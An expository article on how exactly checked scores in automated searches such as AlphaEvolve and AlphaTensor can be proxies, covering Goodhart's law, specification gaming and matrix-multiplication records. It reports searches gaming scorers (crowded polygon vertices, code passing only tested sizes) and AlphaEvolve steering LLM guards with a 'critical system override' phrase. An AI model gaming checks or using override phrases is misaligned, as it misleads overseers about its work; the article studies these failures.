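# When an exactly checked score is only a proxy for what its designers wanted

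## What an exact check settles and what it leaves open

An automated search is a computer program that looks for an object meeting some description, such as an algorithm with fewer steps than any known one. It suits problems where a good answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. One example is the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in n-dimensional space, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 and arithmetic modulo 3, such that no three of the points lie on a line. In dimension 8 the space has only 6,561 points, but *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) puts the size of the search space at around 3^1,600. That is far too large to go through, but a laptop can check one proposed set of 512 points in about a second or less. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the computer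 goes through the 130,816 pairs and looks up whether each pair's third point is also in the set.

### The loop

Searches of this kind run in a loop. One part of the program proposes a candidate, and a checker discards it if it is invalid, which here means that three of its points lie on a line. A score then ranks the remaining candidates, here by number of points, and the proposing part uses the best of them to make its next attempt.

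Four systems from Google DeepMind work this way. AlphaTensor (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*) searched for recipes for multiplying small matrices. Its score was the number of multiplications in the recipe, with measured running time added in some runs. AlphaDev (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*) searched for short machine-level programs, mostly ones that sort a handful of numbers. Its score combined correct output with either the number of instructions or the measured running time. FunSearch (Romera-Paredes and colleagues) searched for small programs that build large cap sets or pack items into bins. Its score was the size of the set or how few bins the items filled. AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*)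 searches for better versions of whole files of code, both for mathematical problems and for parts of Google's computing systems. Its score comes mainly from an evaluation function that the user writes.

The systems differ a good deal in how they propose candidates. In AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, a neural network proposes them. It learns by reinforcement, playing a single-player game many times and adjusting itself to earn more reward. AlphaTensor's game both checks and scores a recipe. It starts from a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones that encodes the matrix product. Each move represents one multiplication, subtracts that multiplication's contribution from the table, and lowers the score by one point. If the table reaches all zeros, the moves add up to the full product, so the recipe must be correct, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications.

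FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use large language models to write the candidates. In FunSearch, the model receives two earlier programs, sorted by score, and writes a new one. An evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it exceeds its time or memory limit or produces an invalid output. Otherwise, the program goes into a database with its score and can appear in a later prompt. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used on the order of a million samples from the language model to get their results, which is practical only because each evaluation takes little compute.

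AlphaEvolve's users must supply an evaluation function, h, which takes a solution and returns one or more numbers. For mathematical problems h is usually very simple. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a search for the largest graph (a network of points and links) with some property. Here h runs the candidate program to produce a graph, checks that the property holds, and returns the graph's size. In their summary, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". Users can also put background material and instructions into the prompt, which may influence what the model writes. If they want something that is hard to put into h, such as a simple program, they can have a language model grade the candidates. AlphaEvolve either adds these grades to the scores from h or discards the candidates that fall short. Unlike a count of the points in a graph, a model's grade can be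 mistaken. A candidate does not rank higher for having a quality that users want but that neither h nor a grade covers.

### Is it right, and is it what we wanted?

A computer can sometimes establish beyond doubt whether a reported score is correct. To check whether the score measures what people wanted, it would need a description of what they wanted. Once somebody writes that description in a form a computer can test, it becomes another, longer score, and one can again ask whether it measures what people wanted.

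The small task of sorting three numbers illustrates both questions. A comparator compares the numbers at two positions in a list and swaps them if the earlier one is larger. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators that puts every possible input into ascending order. Three comparators are enough for three numbers. The first compares positions 1 and 2, the second compares positions 2 and 3, and the third compares positions 1 and 2 again.

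Nobody can test a network of comparators on every input, since there are infinitely many. *Optimal Sorting Networks* (Bundala and Závodný, 2013) states a standard lemma that such a network sorts every input if and only if it sorts every input made up of zeros and ones. A network with three positions therefore needs to be tested on only eight inputs.

| Input | After comparing 1 and 2 | After comparing 2 and 3 | After comparing 1 and 2 again |
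|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 010 | 001 | 001 |
| 011 | 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 010 | 001 | 001 |
| 101 | 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 110 | 110 | 101 | 011 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |

Every row ends in order, so by the lemma the network sorts every input. The proof of the lemma starts from the fact that a comparator outputs the smaller and the larger of two values. If a relabelling f never reverses the order of the numbers, then min(f(x), f(y)) = f(min(x, y)), and the same holds for the maximum, so relabelling before the network gives the same output as relabelling after it. Now suppose that a network fails on some input and leaves a larger number b ahead of a smaller number a. If we relabel every number up to a as 0 and every number above a as 1, the input consists of zeros and ones, and the network leaves a 1 ahead of a 0. A network that fails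 on some input therefore also fails on an input of zeros and ones.

For three numbers, the lemma's eight tests save no work, because three different numbers can arrive in only six orders and testing those would do just as well. For ten numbers, the lemma reduces the number of tests from 3,628,800 to 1,024. The tests are conclusive only when a theorem covers the kind of candidate being tested, and the lemma covers only networks of comparators. A program that counts the zeros in its input, prints that many zeros and fills the rest with ones would pass all eight tests, but it would turn 5, 2, 9 into 1, 1, 1.

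The table shows whether the network sorts, but not how long it takes to run on a chip. That time depends on how many machine instructions each comparator turns into and how many of those the processor can run at the same time.

The test also doesn't check how a network orders ties. Suppose a network sorts records of people by age, the records arrive in the order Ann (30), Bob (30), Cy (20), and a comparator swaps two records only when the earlier one is older. The network above returns Cy, Ann, Bob, which keeps Ann ahead of Bob. A different network, which compares positions 1 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, also has three comparators and passes all eight tests. But its first step swaps Ann with Cy and the other two change nothing, so it returns Cy, Bob, Ann. Only the first network is stable, meaning that it always keeps tied records in their original order. Some software relies on stability,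 for example when it sorts by one column and then by another.

### The terms

The eight tests are an *exact check* on comparator networks. An exact check never passes a wrong candidate and never reports a wrong value for the quantity it measures, but it may reject good candidates. For example, FunSearch's evaluator discards a program that runs past its time limit, even if the program would have produced an excellent cap set a minute later. The search then loses a good program, but no false record enters the database.

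The *score* is the number that a search tries to raise or lower, which here is the number of comparators. The *intended goal* is what the designers wanted the search to deliver, whether or not they wrote it down. A *proxy* is a quantity that people score because they think it tracks the intended goal. The number of comparators is a proxy if people count them because fewer comparators tend to make a faster sort. An *omitted quantity* is something the designers care about that the score leaves out. For someone sorting customer records, the order of ties could be one.

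The same score can therefore be a proxy for one person and the goal itself for another. A mathematician who wants to know the smallest number of comparators that can sort three numbers doesn't need to measure how fast the sort runs.

Designers often say whether their score measures what they wanted or is only a proxy for it. Mankowitz and colleagues write that the length of a program is "only a proxy" for its performance, and for programs with branches, where a shorter program is not always faster, they scored measured running time instead. Running time is closer to what they wanted, but the measurement is not exact because other processes on the same machine disturb the timing. They therefore repeated it many times, took the fifth percentile and reported a confidence interval, none of which is needed when counting instructions. Fawzi and colleagues name numerical stability (roughly, how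 well an algorithm keeps rounding errors small) and energy use as metrics they did not consider.

Big-O notation is the most common measure in the theory of algorithms that leaves things out by design. It gives an upper bound on how a quantity, such as the number of steps an algorithm takes, grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors and slower-growing terms. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n×n matrices takes n³ multiplications and n³ − n² additions, so its total number of operations is O(n³). When applied to running time, the notation describes what the entry *asymptotic time complexity* (1999) in the Dictionary of Algorithms and Data Structures calls limiting behaviour, as the size of the problem goes to infinity. Two algorithms that take 2n² and 1,000n² steps are both O(n²), even though the second takes 500 times as many steps.

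### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975, usually runs: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." As a universal statement this is too strong, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when it holds. In their model the intended goal G equals the proxy M plus a discrepancy ξ:

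G = M + ξ

They then ask whether G and M remain correlated among cases with increasingly high M. The answer depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Long tails make Goodhart's law more likely to apply. In the weak form of the law, raising M further doesn't improve G, and in the strong form it lowers G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses the same equation and also describes a case with no Goodhart effect, in which M stays informative and G rises to its maximum along with M.

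In these terms, an exact check guarantees that the reported M is the true M, but it puts no limit on ξ. Because the model treats both quantities as random, it is more useful for thinking about when to expect trouble than for judging a particular algorithm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a practical difficulty as well. A strong search can move outside the range of candidates in which proxy and goal were correlated, and a weaker search over the same problem may have given no sign that this would happen.

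*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded the system for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put its bottom face on top, and collected the reward. It could do this even if the height was measured exactly.

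## A faulty check and a correct check of the wrong thing

In the robot arm case, the designers chose the wrong quantity to measure. Other searches fail because the checker calculates the score incorrectly, or calculates it correctly only on the inputs that somebody thought to test. Stories about automated searches that "cheat" often treat these failures as the same, although each needs a different fix.

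The two cases differ in whether a perfect checker of the same quantity would remove the problem. For example, a bug might make the program that counts comparators skip any that repeats an earlier one. It would then report two comparators for the three-number network whose last comparator repeats its first. A perfect counter would report three, which would remove the problem.

A perfect checker that ran the same eight tests would still pass the program that counts zeros, because the program's answers to those eight are right. Only a perfect checker that covered every input would reject it. The network that returns Bob ahead of Ann would pass even that checker, which tests whether the ages are in order but not how ties are ordered.

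So one has to ask the question twice, once for the inputs already tested and once for every possible input.

| What went wrong | Would a perfect checker on the same inputs remove the problem? | Would a perfect checker on every input remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The checker miscomputes the score | Yes | Yes |
| The score is right on the tested inputs only | No | Yes |
| The score is right everywhere but is not the quantity people wanted | No | No |

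### Scores that came out wrong

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes running AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Many of the scorers used ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, or approximated integrals and areas. AlphaEvolve tries thousands of candidates and keeps the ones that score best, including any that score well by mistake. A small error in a rare case therefore matters more than it would if a person tried a few candidates by hand, when it would do little harm.

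One of the problems comes from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at equal distance. Terence Tao, one of the four people who ran the study, writes in *math discovery at scale* (2025) that the first scorer accepted distances as equal if they agreed to some high precision, and that AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points in almost the same place. If four vertices lie within a trillionth of a unit of each other, their distances from a fifth vertex differ by at most a trillionth, so a scorer with a looser tolerance counts them as equal, though exact arithmetic would show that they differ.

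The repaired scorer scales each polygon so that its farthest vertices are one unit apart. For each vertex, it finds the four distances that are closest to equal, measures how unequal they are, and divides this error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. Crowding the vertices together no longer improves the score, because a shortest side of a thousandth multiplies the error by a million. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none in which every vertex has four. The arithmetic is still inexact, so a polygon that did have four would need a separate proof.

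A tolerance does no harm if a theorem guarantees an exact solution nearby. Georgiev and colleagues searched for an arrangement of spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere without overlapping, and they accepted a total overlap of around 10⁻²⁰. They then used known results to prove that an exact arrangement of 593 spheres exists close to the approximate one.

The very first problem they tried went wrong in a similar way to the polygons. It asks for a function f that makes the following ratio as large as possible:

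min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411. The scorer let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. Every run eventually produced a wildly irregular function whose integrals were estimated so badly that it received an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only step functions with a fixed step size. A computer can calculate the integrals of such functions exactly, as sums, instead of estimating them.

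For the moving sofa problem, they built a more cautious scorer from the start. The problem asks for the largest flat shape that can pass around a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve supplied the path as a list of positions, so a scorer that checked only those positions could have missed a sofa that cut through a wall while moving from one to the next. The scorer therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor throughout the move. This score can be too low but never too high. For a three-dimensional sofa, it guarantees a volume of at least 1.81, and the team estimates 1.84. Two earlier designs had volumes of about 1.74 and 1.77.

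The two failures can be hard to tell apart. Another of the 67 problems is to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a network can contain, given its share of all possible links. The answer is a curve, which the mathematician Alexander Razborov had already determined. AlphaEvolve had to return 100 networks, each giving one point on or above the curve. The scorer joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area earned a better score. AlphaEvolve soon achieved a smaller area than the one under the true curve. Parts of that curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can run below it, through combinations of link and triangle shares that no network has.

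The computer correctly measured the area under the straight lines, but the team wanted the area under a valid upper bound on the curve, and the straight lines were not one. As a measure of what the team wanted, the score was wrong, and a perfect checker would have fixed it. We can tell whether a perfect checker would fix a score only after someone has specified which quantity the score should measure. To repair the scorer, the team drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with slope 3 to the right. A known inequality guarantees that the true curve never rises above any of these lines, so the area under all of them cannot be smaller than the area under the true curve. AlphaEvolve then converged on Razborov's curve.

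A checker can also mark down a right answer. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asks guards two yes-or-no questions and then opens one of three doors, which hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that guarantee $110 if the guards follow their rules, but this strategy earned only $83 on average because the convoluted wording confused the models. After many rewordings, AlphaEvolve found a question that earned the full $110. It began with an announcement of "a critical system override" and included an instruction to answer truthfully.

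### Right on the tests

Demmel, Henry and colleagues describe a recent programming contest in *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (September 2026), which proposes accuracy tests for matrix software. A software company had asked for the fastest code for batched QR decomposition on a graphics processor. A QR decomposition writes a matrix as the product of two simpler ones, the first with perpendicular columns of length one and the second with only zeros below its diagonal. "Batched" means the code receives many matrices at once. The contest drew about 15,000 submissions, many of them faster than the best available code from the chip maker Nvidia.

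To appear on the leader board, an entry had to pass the company's tests, which were partly meant to exclude some less accurate methods. The company invited the people behind the fastest entries to an event, but one declined, saying he had read neither the specification nor the code his language model had written. The next day, several collaborators of Demmel and colleagues reported that when they ran some of the leading entries on matrix sizes outside the test code, the entries crashed because they could handle only the sizes in the tests.

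This anecdote is second-hand and doesn't include a count of the entries that crashed, but there is no suggestion that the tests gave wrong results on the sizes they covered. A perfect checker for those sizes would have produced the same leader board. Rejecting the crashing entries would have required checking other sizes too. Demmel and colleagues call it "gaming" when software earns a better grade than it deserves, even unintentionally, by doing well on the test cases but not on all difficult cases. That definition applies here even though a competitor who never read his own code could hardly have meant to exploit the choice of matrix sizes.

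Georgiev and colleagues report a tidier example, from a problem set at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place non-overlapping rectangular tiles on an n×n grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. The smallest possible number is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. For n = 36 this gives 45 tiles, against 70 for an easy construction that uses 2n − 2. The team prompted AlphaEvolve for a program that works for every n. The scorer counted the tiles correctly on each grid it checked, but it ran the programs only on perfect squares such as 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that are optimal for every perfect square. The team then ran one of them on all the other sizes, and it was optimal for only some of them.

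More tests would narrow the gap but not close it, because there are infinitely many grids and far too many floating-point matrices to try. Demmel and colleagues add that if the code is secret, passing a test once doesn't guarantee passing it again, because the software could switch algorithms when the hardware changes or choose one at random. The lemma about zeros and ones closes the gap for comparator networks, but most software has no such lemma.

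Sometimes people can prove what they need after the search. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for small sets that contain a line in every direction, in three-dimensional space with arithmetic modulo a prime. The scorer tested each construction on many large primes. Deep Think, another Google system, then found a proof for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. A third system, AlphaProof, translated this proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof against a formally written statement.

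### A valid proof of an easier question

When Lean accepts a proof of a statement about every n, there are no values of n left to test. Although Lean itself could in principle contain errors, for practical purposes it is a perfect checker of whether a proof establishes its statement, but somebody still has to write the statement.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the open problems Erdős left behind, and it listed 1,179 of them by early 2026. At the end of November 2025, Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved number 124 in Lean. The problem starts from a few whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. One example is 3, 4 and 7, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from a list of all the powers of each number, with each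 entry used at most once.

The difficulty depends on whether the list includes 1, the zeroth power of every number. It does in the version that Aristotle proved, where the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. A known result, Brown's criterion, then applies. Under this criterion, if a list in increasing order starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries, each used at most once.

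To see that the powers meet the criterion, take any entry x. For each number d, let dᵐ be the first power of d that is at least x. The powers of d below x add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the numbers d, these sums total at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x is at most 1 more than the sum of the entries before it, which completes the proof.

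Without the 1s, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and no entries add up to 1, 2, 5 or 6. Brown's criterion no longer applies, so it is harder to determine whether the gaps ever stop. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed this harder question, with the small powers left out, in a 1996 paper. Erdős posed the easier one on his own in two little-known problem collections in 1997.

Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as saying that Erdős left out a key hypothesis, and that nobody noticed until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran Aristotle on the problem. Aristotle found the solution within hours. Bloom is less sure that this was a mistake. He suggests in Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, that Erdős may have had the hard version in mind and miswritten it, but calls this pure speculation. The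 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which Bloom takes as weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it.

In the same discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knows the Erdős problems to confirm the Lean statement before everyone got excited. The easy version came from the problem's published wording, not from the translation into Lean. Alexeev believed that the Lean statement faithfully expressed the wording on the website, in a slightly stronger form, and the website followed what Erdős had published in 1997. If there was a slip, Erdős made it when he wrote the problem down, and a proof checker cannot detect that kind of mistake.

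Problem 124 is only one case, but *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happens. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, on the 700 problems that the website then listed as open. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and its built-in verifier, also a language model, accepted 212 answers. Mathematicians graded these by hand and set 12 aside as ambiguous, for instance because the question was too open-ended.

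| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the question Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct answer to the question Erdős meant | 13 |

A perfect checker of proofs would have rejected the 137 flawed answers and passed the other 63, but about four in five of those 63 miss the question. People made these judgements, so the counts are not exact. On one answer, five mathematicians split four to one over whether a step needed more justification, and they still disagreed after a debate. Deciding whether answers addressed the right question and searching the literature for earlier solutions were together the longest and hardest part of the work.

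The share would probably be lower if people wrote the statements in Lean beforehand. Most of the mismatches arose because Aletheia had not received the website's definitions and confused different meanings of a technical term, such as two kinds of convolution. Writing a statement in Lean requires choosing one meaning. Feng and colleagues write that formal verification "cannot help" with flawed or misread problems. That seems a little too strong for these cases, provided that whoever writes the statement picks the right meaning. Their claim does hold where the website had copied a problem wrongly or Erdős had left something out.

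### When nobody notices

One reply is that a misstated problem is an ordinary error. Mathematicians forget conditions, somebody notices, and the next proof answers the corrected question. Erdős problem 728 is an example. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the wording on the website was vague and Erdős's intent was unclear. People worked through this on the website's forum, and the problem now counts as fully solved by AI.

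Automated searches also reveal such errors. The easy argument for problem 124 went unnoticed for 28 years, until Aristotle found it. In the AlphaEvolve study, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew the full range of values for which a certain inequality about polynomials holds. AlphaEvolve's results suggested a larger range, and the team realised that it had forgotten to use one of its own conditions. Joseph Myers proposed in the forum discussion that someone run an AI system on every entry in formal-conjectures, a collection of open problems written in Lean, and report any misstated ones. Feng and colleagues plan to propose revised wording for the 50 problems where Aletheia's answers did not address the intended question.

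The reply is right as long as something reveals the error. The triangle curve's score was better than the known optimum, and the proof for problem 124 was so short that Bloom compared the problem to a competition question. Erdős problem 75 had no such sign. Aletheia's solution was correct, the problem it solved was not trivial, and the website had copied the wording accurately from a paper by Erdős. Feng and colleagues learned that the formulation in that paper was itself flawed only after consulting outside experts.

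Searches are also more likely to solve misstated problems than correctly stated ones if the mistake makes the problem easier. A mistake that makes a problem harder usually leaves it unsolved, so nobody has a reason to reread it. Misstatements should therefore be more common among old problems that a machine suddenly solves than in the list as a whole.

Errors are harder to spot when the statement depends on technical definitions. Buzzard's example is the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, an open problem that says two quantities attached to a certain kind of curve are equal. In November 2025, Lean's main library defined the curves but neither of the quantities. Stating the conjecture would have required writing both definitions, and a mistake in either would change what a proof establishes without making the proof invalid. Definitions need careful checking in any Lean proof, including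 the 2026 one about the amount of computation needed to multiply large matrices.

People also have to read the statements and check that they match the original questions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, all with proofs checked in Lean. A few specialists can do this for ten statements, but OpenAI later released 722 manuscripts, from about 4,000 attempted problems.

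## Fewer multiplications, total arithmetic and running time

Everyone agrees on what the product of two matrices is, a computer can check exactly whether a proposed method produces it, and the method's multiplications are easy to count. But people count multiplications largely because they want fast computation, and speed also depends on the additions, the movement of data and the chip.

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The schoolbook method finds the entry in row i and column k of a product C = AB by multiplying each entry in row i of A by the matching entry in column k of B and adding the results. For 2×2 matrices, for example, c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Computing all four entries takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven multiplications. In *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, Moran, Schwartz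 and Yuan (2026) write it out as follows.

| Seven products | Entries of C |
|---|---|
| p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ |
| p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ | c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅ |
| p₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂) | c₂₁ = p₂ + p₄ |
| p₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁) | c₂₂ = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆ |
| p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ | |
| p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | |
| p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | |

In p₃ + p₅, the term a₁₁b₂₂ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels and leaves the schoolbook formula for c₁₂.

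Strassen's method uses one fewer multiplication than the schoolbook method, but 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4. This is not worthwhile for single numbers, but it is when the entries are themselves large blocks of numbers. Adding two blocks with 1,000 rows and columns takes one operation per entry, while multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes about 2,000. The order of the factors matters when multiplying matrices, and the formulas remain correct for blocks because they always keep the factor from A on the left and the factor from B on the right.

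One can therefore cut two large n × n matrices into four blocks each, compute their product from seven block multiplications, and do each of those multiplications the same way. Doubling n then multiplies the number of multiplications by seven instead of eight, so the total grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807, instead of n³.

Fawzi and colleagues point out that Shmuel Winograd already had a method for 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, but it works only when the order in which entries are multiplied makes no difference. The order does matter when the entries are themselves matrix blocks, so the method can't be applied recursively and doesn't count towards the record.

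### A method as a sum of tables

A computer can search for such methods if matrix multiplication is represented as a three-dimensional table T, with one axis each for the entries of A, B and C. A cell holds 1 if the product of its entry of A and its entry of B is one of the terms added to get its entry of C, and 0 otherwise. The table has 64 cells and 8 ones for 2×2 matrices, and 4,096 cells and 64 ones for 4×4 matrices.

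Three lists of coefficients describe one multiplication. The list u gives the combination of entries of A to use as the left factor, v gives the combination of entries of B to use as the right factor, and w gives the multiple of the result to add to each entry of C. The multiplication contributes uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ to cell (i, j, k). Mathematicians call a table of this form a rank-one tensor and write it u ⊗ v ⊗ w. A method with R multiplications is correct exactly when its R rank-one tensors add up to T:

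T = u⁽¹⁾ ⊗ v⁽¹⁾ ⊗ w⁽¹⁾ + … + u⁽ᴿ⁾ ⊗ v⁽ᴿ⁾ ⊗ w⁽ᴿ⁾

Strassen's p₅ has nonzero entries in four cells of the table. It has a 1 in the cell for a₁₂, b₂₂ and c₁₂, where T also has a 1. It has another 1 in the cell for a₁₁, b₂₂ and c₁₂, where T has a 0, and p₃ contributes the −1 that cancels it. The other two entries are −1 because the method subtracts p₅ when computing c₁₁, and other products cancel them.

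To check a 4×4 method, a computer adds up the contributions to each of the 4,096 cells and compares the totals with T. If the coefficients are whole numbers or fractions, the arithmetic involves no rounding. Agreement in every cell proves that the method works for all matrices, so there is no need to test it on examples. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, which sets the search for a better 4×4 method as an open problem, describes a checker that requires fractions such as 1/2 instead of decimals such as 0.5.

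The number of terms is the number of times a method multiplies a combination of entries of A by a combination of entries of B. It does not include additions or multiplications by a fixed constant. The rank of T is the smallest number of terms that can add up to T, so any valid method gives an upper bound on the rank. For 2×2 matrices the rank is 7, so no method can use fewer of these multiplications than Strassen's. For 3×3 matrices the best known method uses 23, and nobody knows whether that is the minimum.

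### AlphaTensor's game

In AlphaTensor's game, each move subtracts one rank-one tensor from T and earns a reward of −1, so reducing the 4×4 table to zeros in 49 moves earns −49. Fawzi and colleagues stop a game after 125 moves. If the table isn't clear by then, they also subtract an upper bound on the rank of the remainder from the agent's score, roughly as if the agent had cleared it by a known but inefficient method. Without a penalty of this kind, the agent might have had an incentive to use up its moves on purpose.

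In ordinary arithmetic, the agent can choose coefficients from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction could exclude some efficient methods. Even so, the agent has more than 10¹² possible moves at each step for most sizes of interest. A neural network selects promising moves, and a tree search explores the moves that could follow.

The network learns partly from its own games and partly from five million artificial examples. Splitting a table into few rank-one tensors is hard, so each example is made in reverse, by adding up randomly chosen rank-one tensors to get a table with one known decomposition. Fawzi and colleagues report that AlphaTensor's best 4×4 method used 49 multiplications with these examples and 64 without them, the same as the schoolbook method.

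### From 49 to 48

Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found 14,235 other methods with 49 multiplications, not equivalent to Strassen's or to each other, but it found none with 48.

It did find a method with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. This is easier because a cell whose contributions add up to 2 counts as zero, but the same method would give wrong answers on ordinary numbers. Fawzi and colleagues tried to repair their 47-multiplication methods by changing some of the ones to minus ones, but a solver proved that no choice of signs works. Other methods with 47 multiplications might still exist in ordinary arithmetic.

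In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 multiplications whose coefficients are complex numbers (a + bi, where i² = −1). Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in 2024. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, objected that complex arithmetic makes the count misleading for people who multiply real matrices. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the method would need between 50 real multiplications, if only one of the 48 is complex, and 144, if all of them are.

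Multiplying two complex matrices takes four real matrix products by the usual method and three by a well-known trick. *The 2M Multiplication Algorithm for Complex Matrices* reduces this to two when the real and imaginary parts are integers. Still, Davis was right that 48 complex multiplications need not be an improvement on 49 real ones for a single pair of real 4×4 matrices. His objection is weaker for very large matrices, because using complex numbers increases the amount of arithmetic by at most a constant factor and leaves the exponent at about 2.792, as he notes.

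Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) resolved this objection in the same month. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, they turned AlphaEvolve's method into one with rational coefficients (whole numbers and fractions), so all 48 multiplications are between real numbers if the matrices are real.

They did this by changing coordinates. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

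(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W

so one can transform A and B, multiply them by a known method and transform the answer back. Absorbing the transformations into the coefficients gives another correct method with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues used the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's method to find a choice of U, V and W that made all the complex coefficients disappear.

Moran and colleagues replace this partly inspired guess with a procedure. They write the lists u, v and w of each term as three matrices O, P and Q. A change of coordinates turns the product M = OPQ into XMX⁻¹, with the same X for every term. If the new method has only real coefficients, every XMX⁻¹ must be real. That is possible only if some matrix S satisfies

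SM = M̄S for every term, and SS̄ = I

where the bar replaces i with −i and I is the identity matrix. Finding S is mostly a matter of solving linear equations. For AlphaEvolve's 4×4 method an S exists, and Moran and colleagues use it to build a rational version. For Kaporin's method none exists, so no change of coordinates makes that one real. The two methods have the same score, and a search that counts only multiplications has no reason to prefer the one that people can convert.

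Whole-number coefficients would be even more convenient, but a change of coordinates can't produce them for AlphaEvolve's method. Changing coordinates doesn't alter a matrix's trace (the sum of its diagonal entries), and a matrix of whole numbers has a whole-number trace. Moran and colleagues found two terms in the method whose matrices M have a product with trace 1/2. The rational version therefore needs division by 2, which is impossible in arithmetic modulo 2.

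| Multiplications | Year | Source | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1969 | Strassen's method, applied twice | Any arithmetic |
| 47 | 2022 | AlphaTensor | Modulo 2 only |
| 48 | 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Complex numbers |
| 48 | 2025 | Dumas and colleagues | Any arithmetic that allows division by 2 |

In August 2026 Epoch AI still listed a method with 47 for complex numbers as unsolved.

### Counting all the operations

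Suppose that a method cuts each matrix into k×k blocks, multiplies r pairs of blocks and performs q other operations on blocks, such as additions and halvings. If it treats each block product in the same way, down to single numbers, the total number of operations C(n) satisfies

C(n) = r × C(n/k) + q × (n/k)²

With C(1) = 1, the solution is

C(n) = (1 + s) × n^(logₖ r) − s × n², where s = q/(r − k²)

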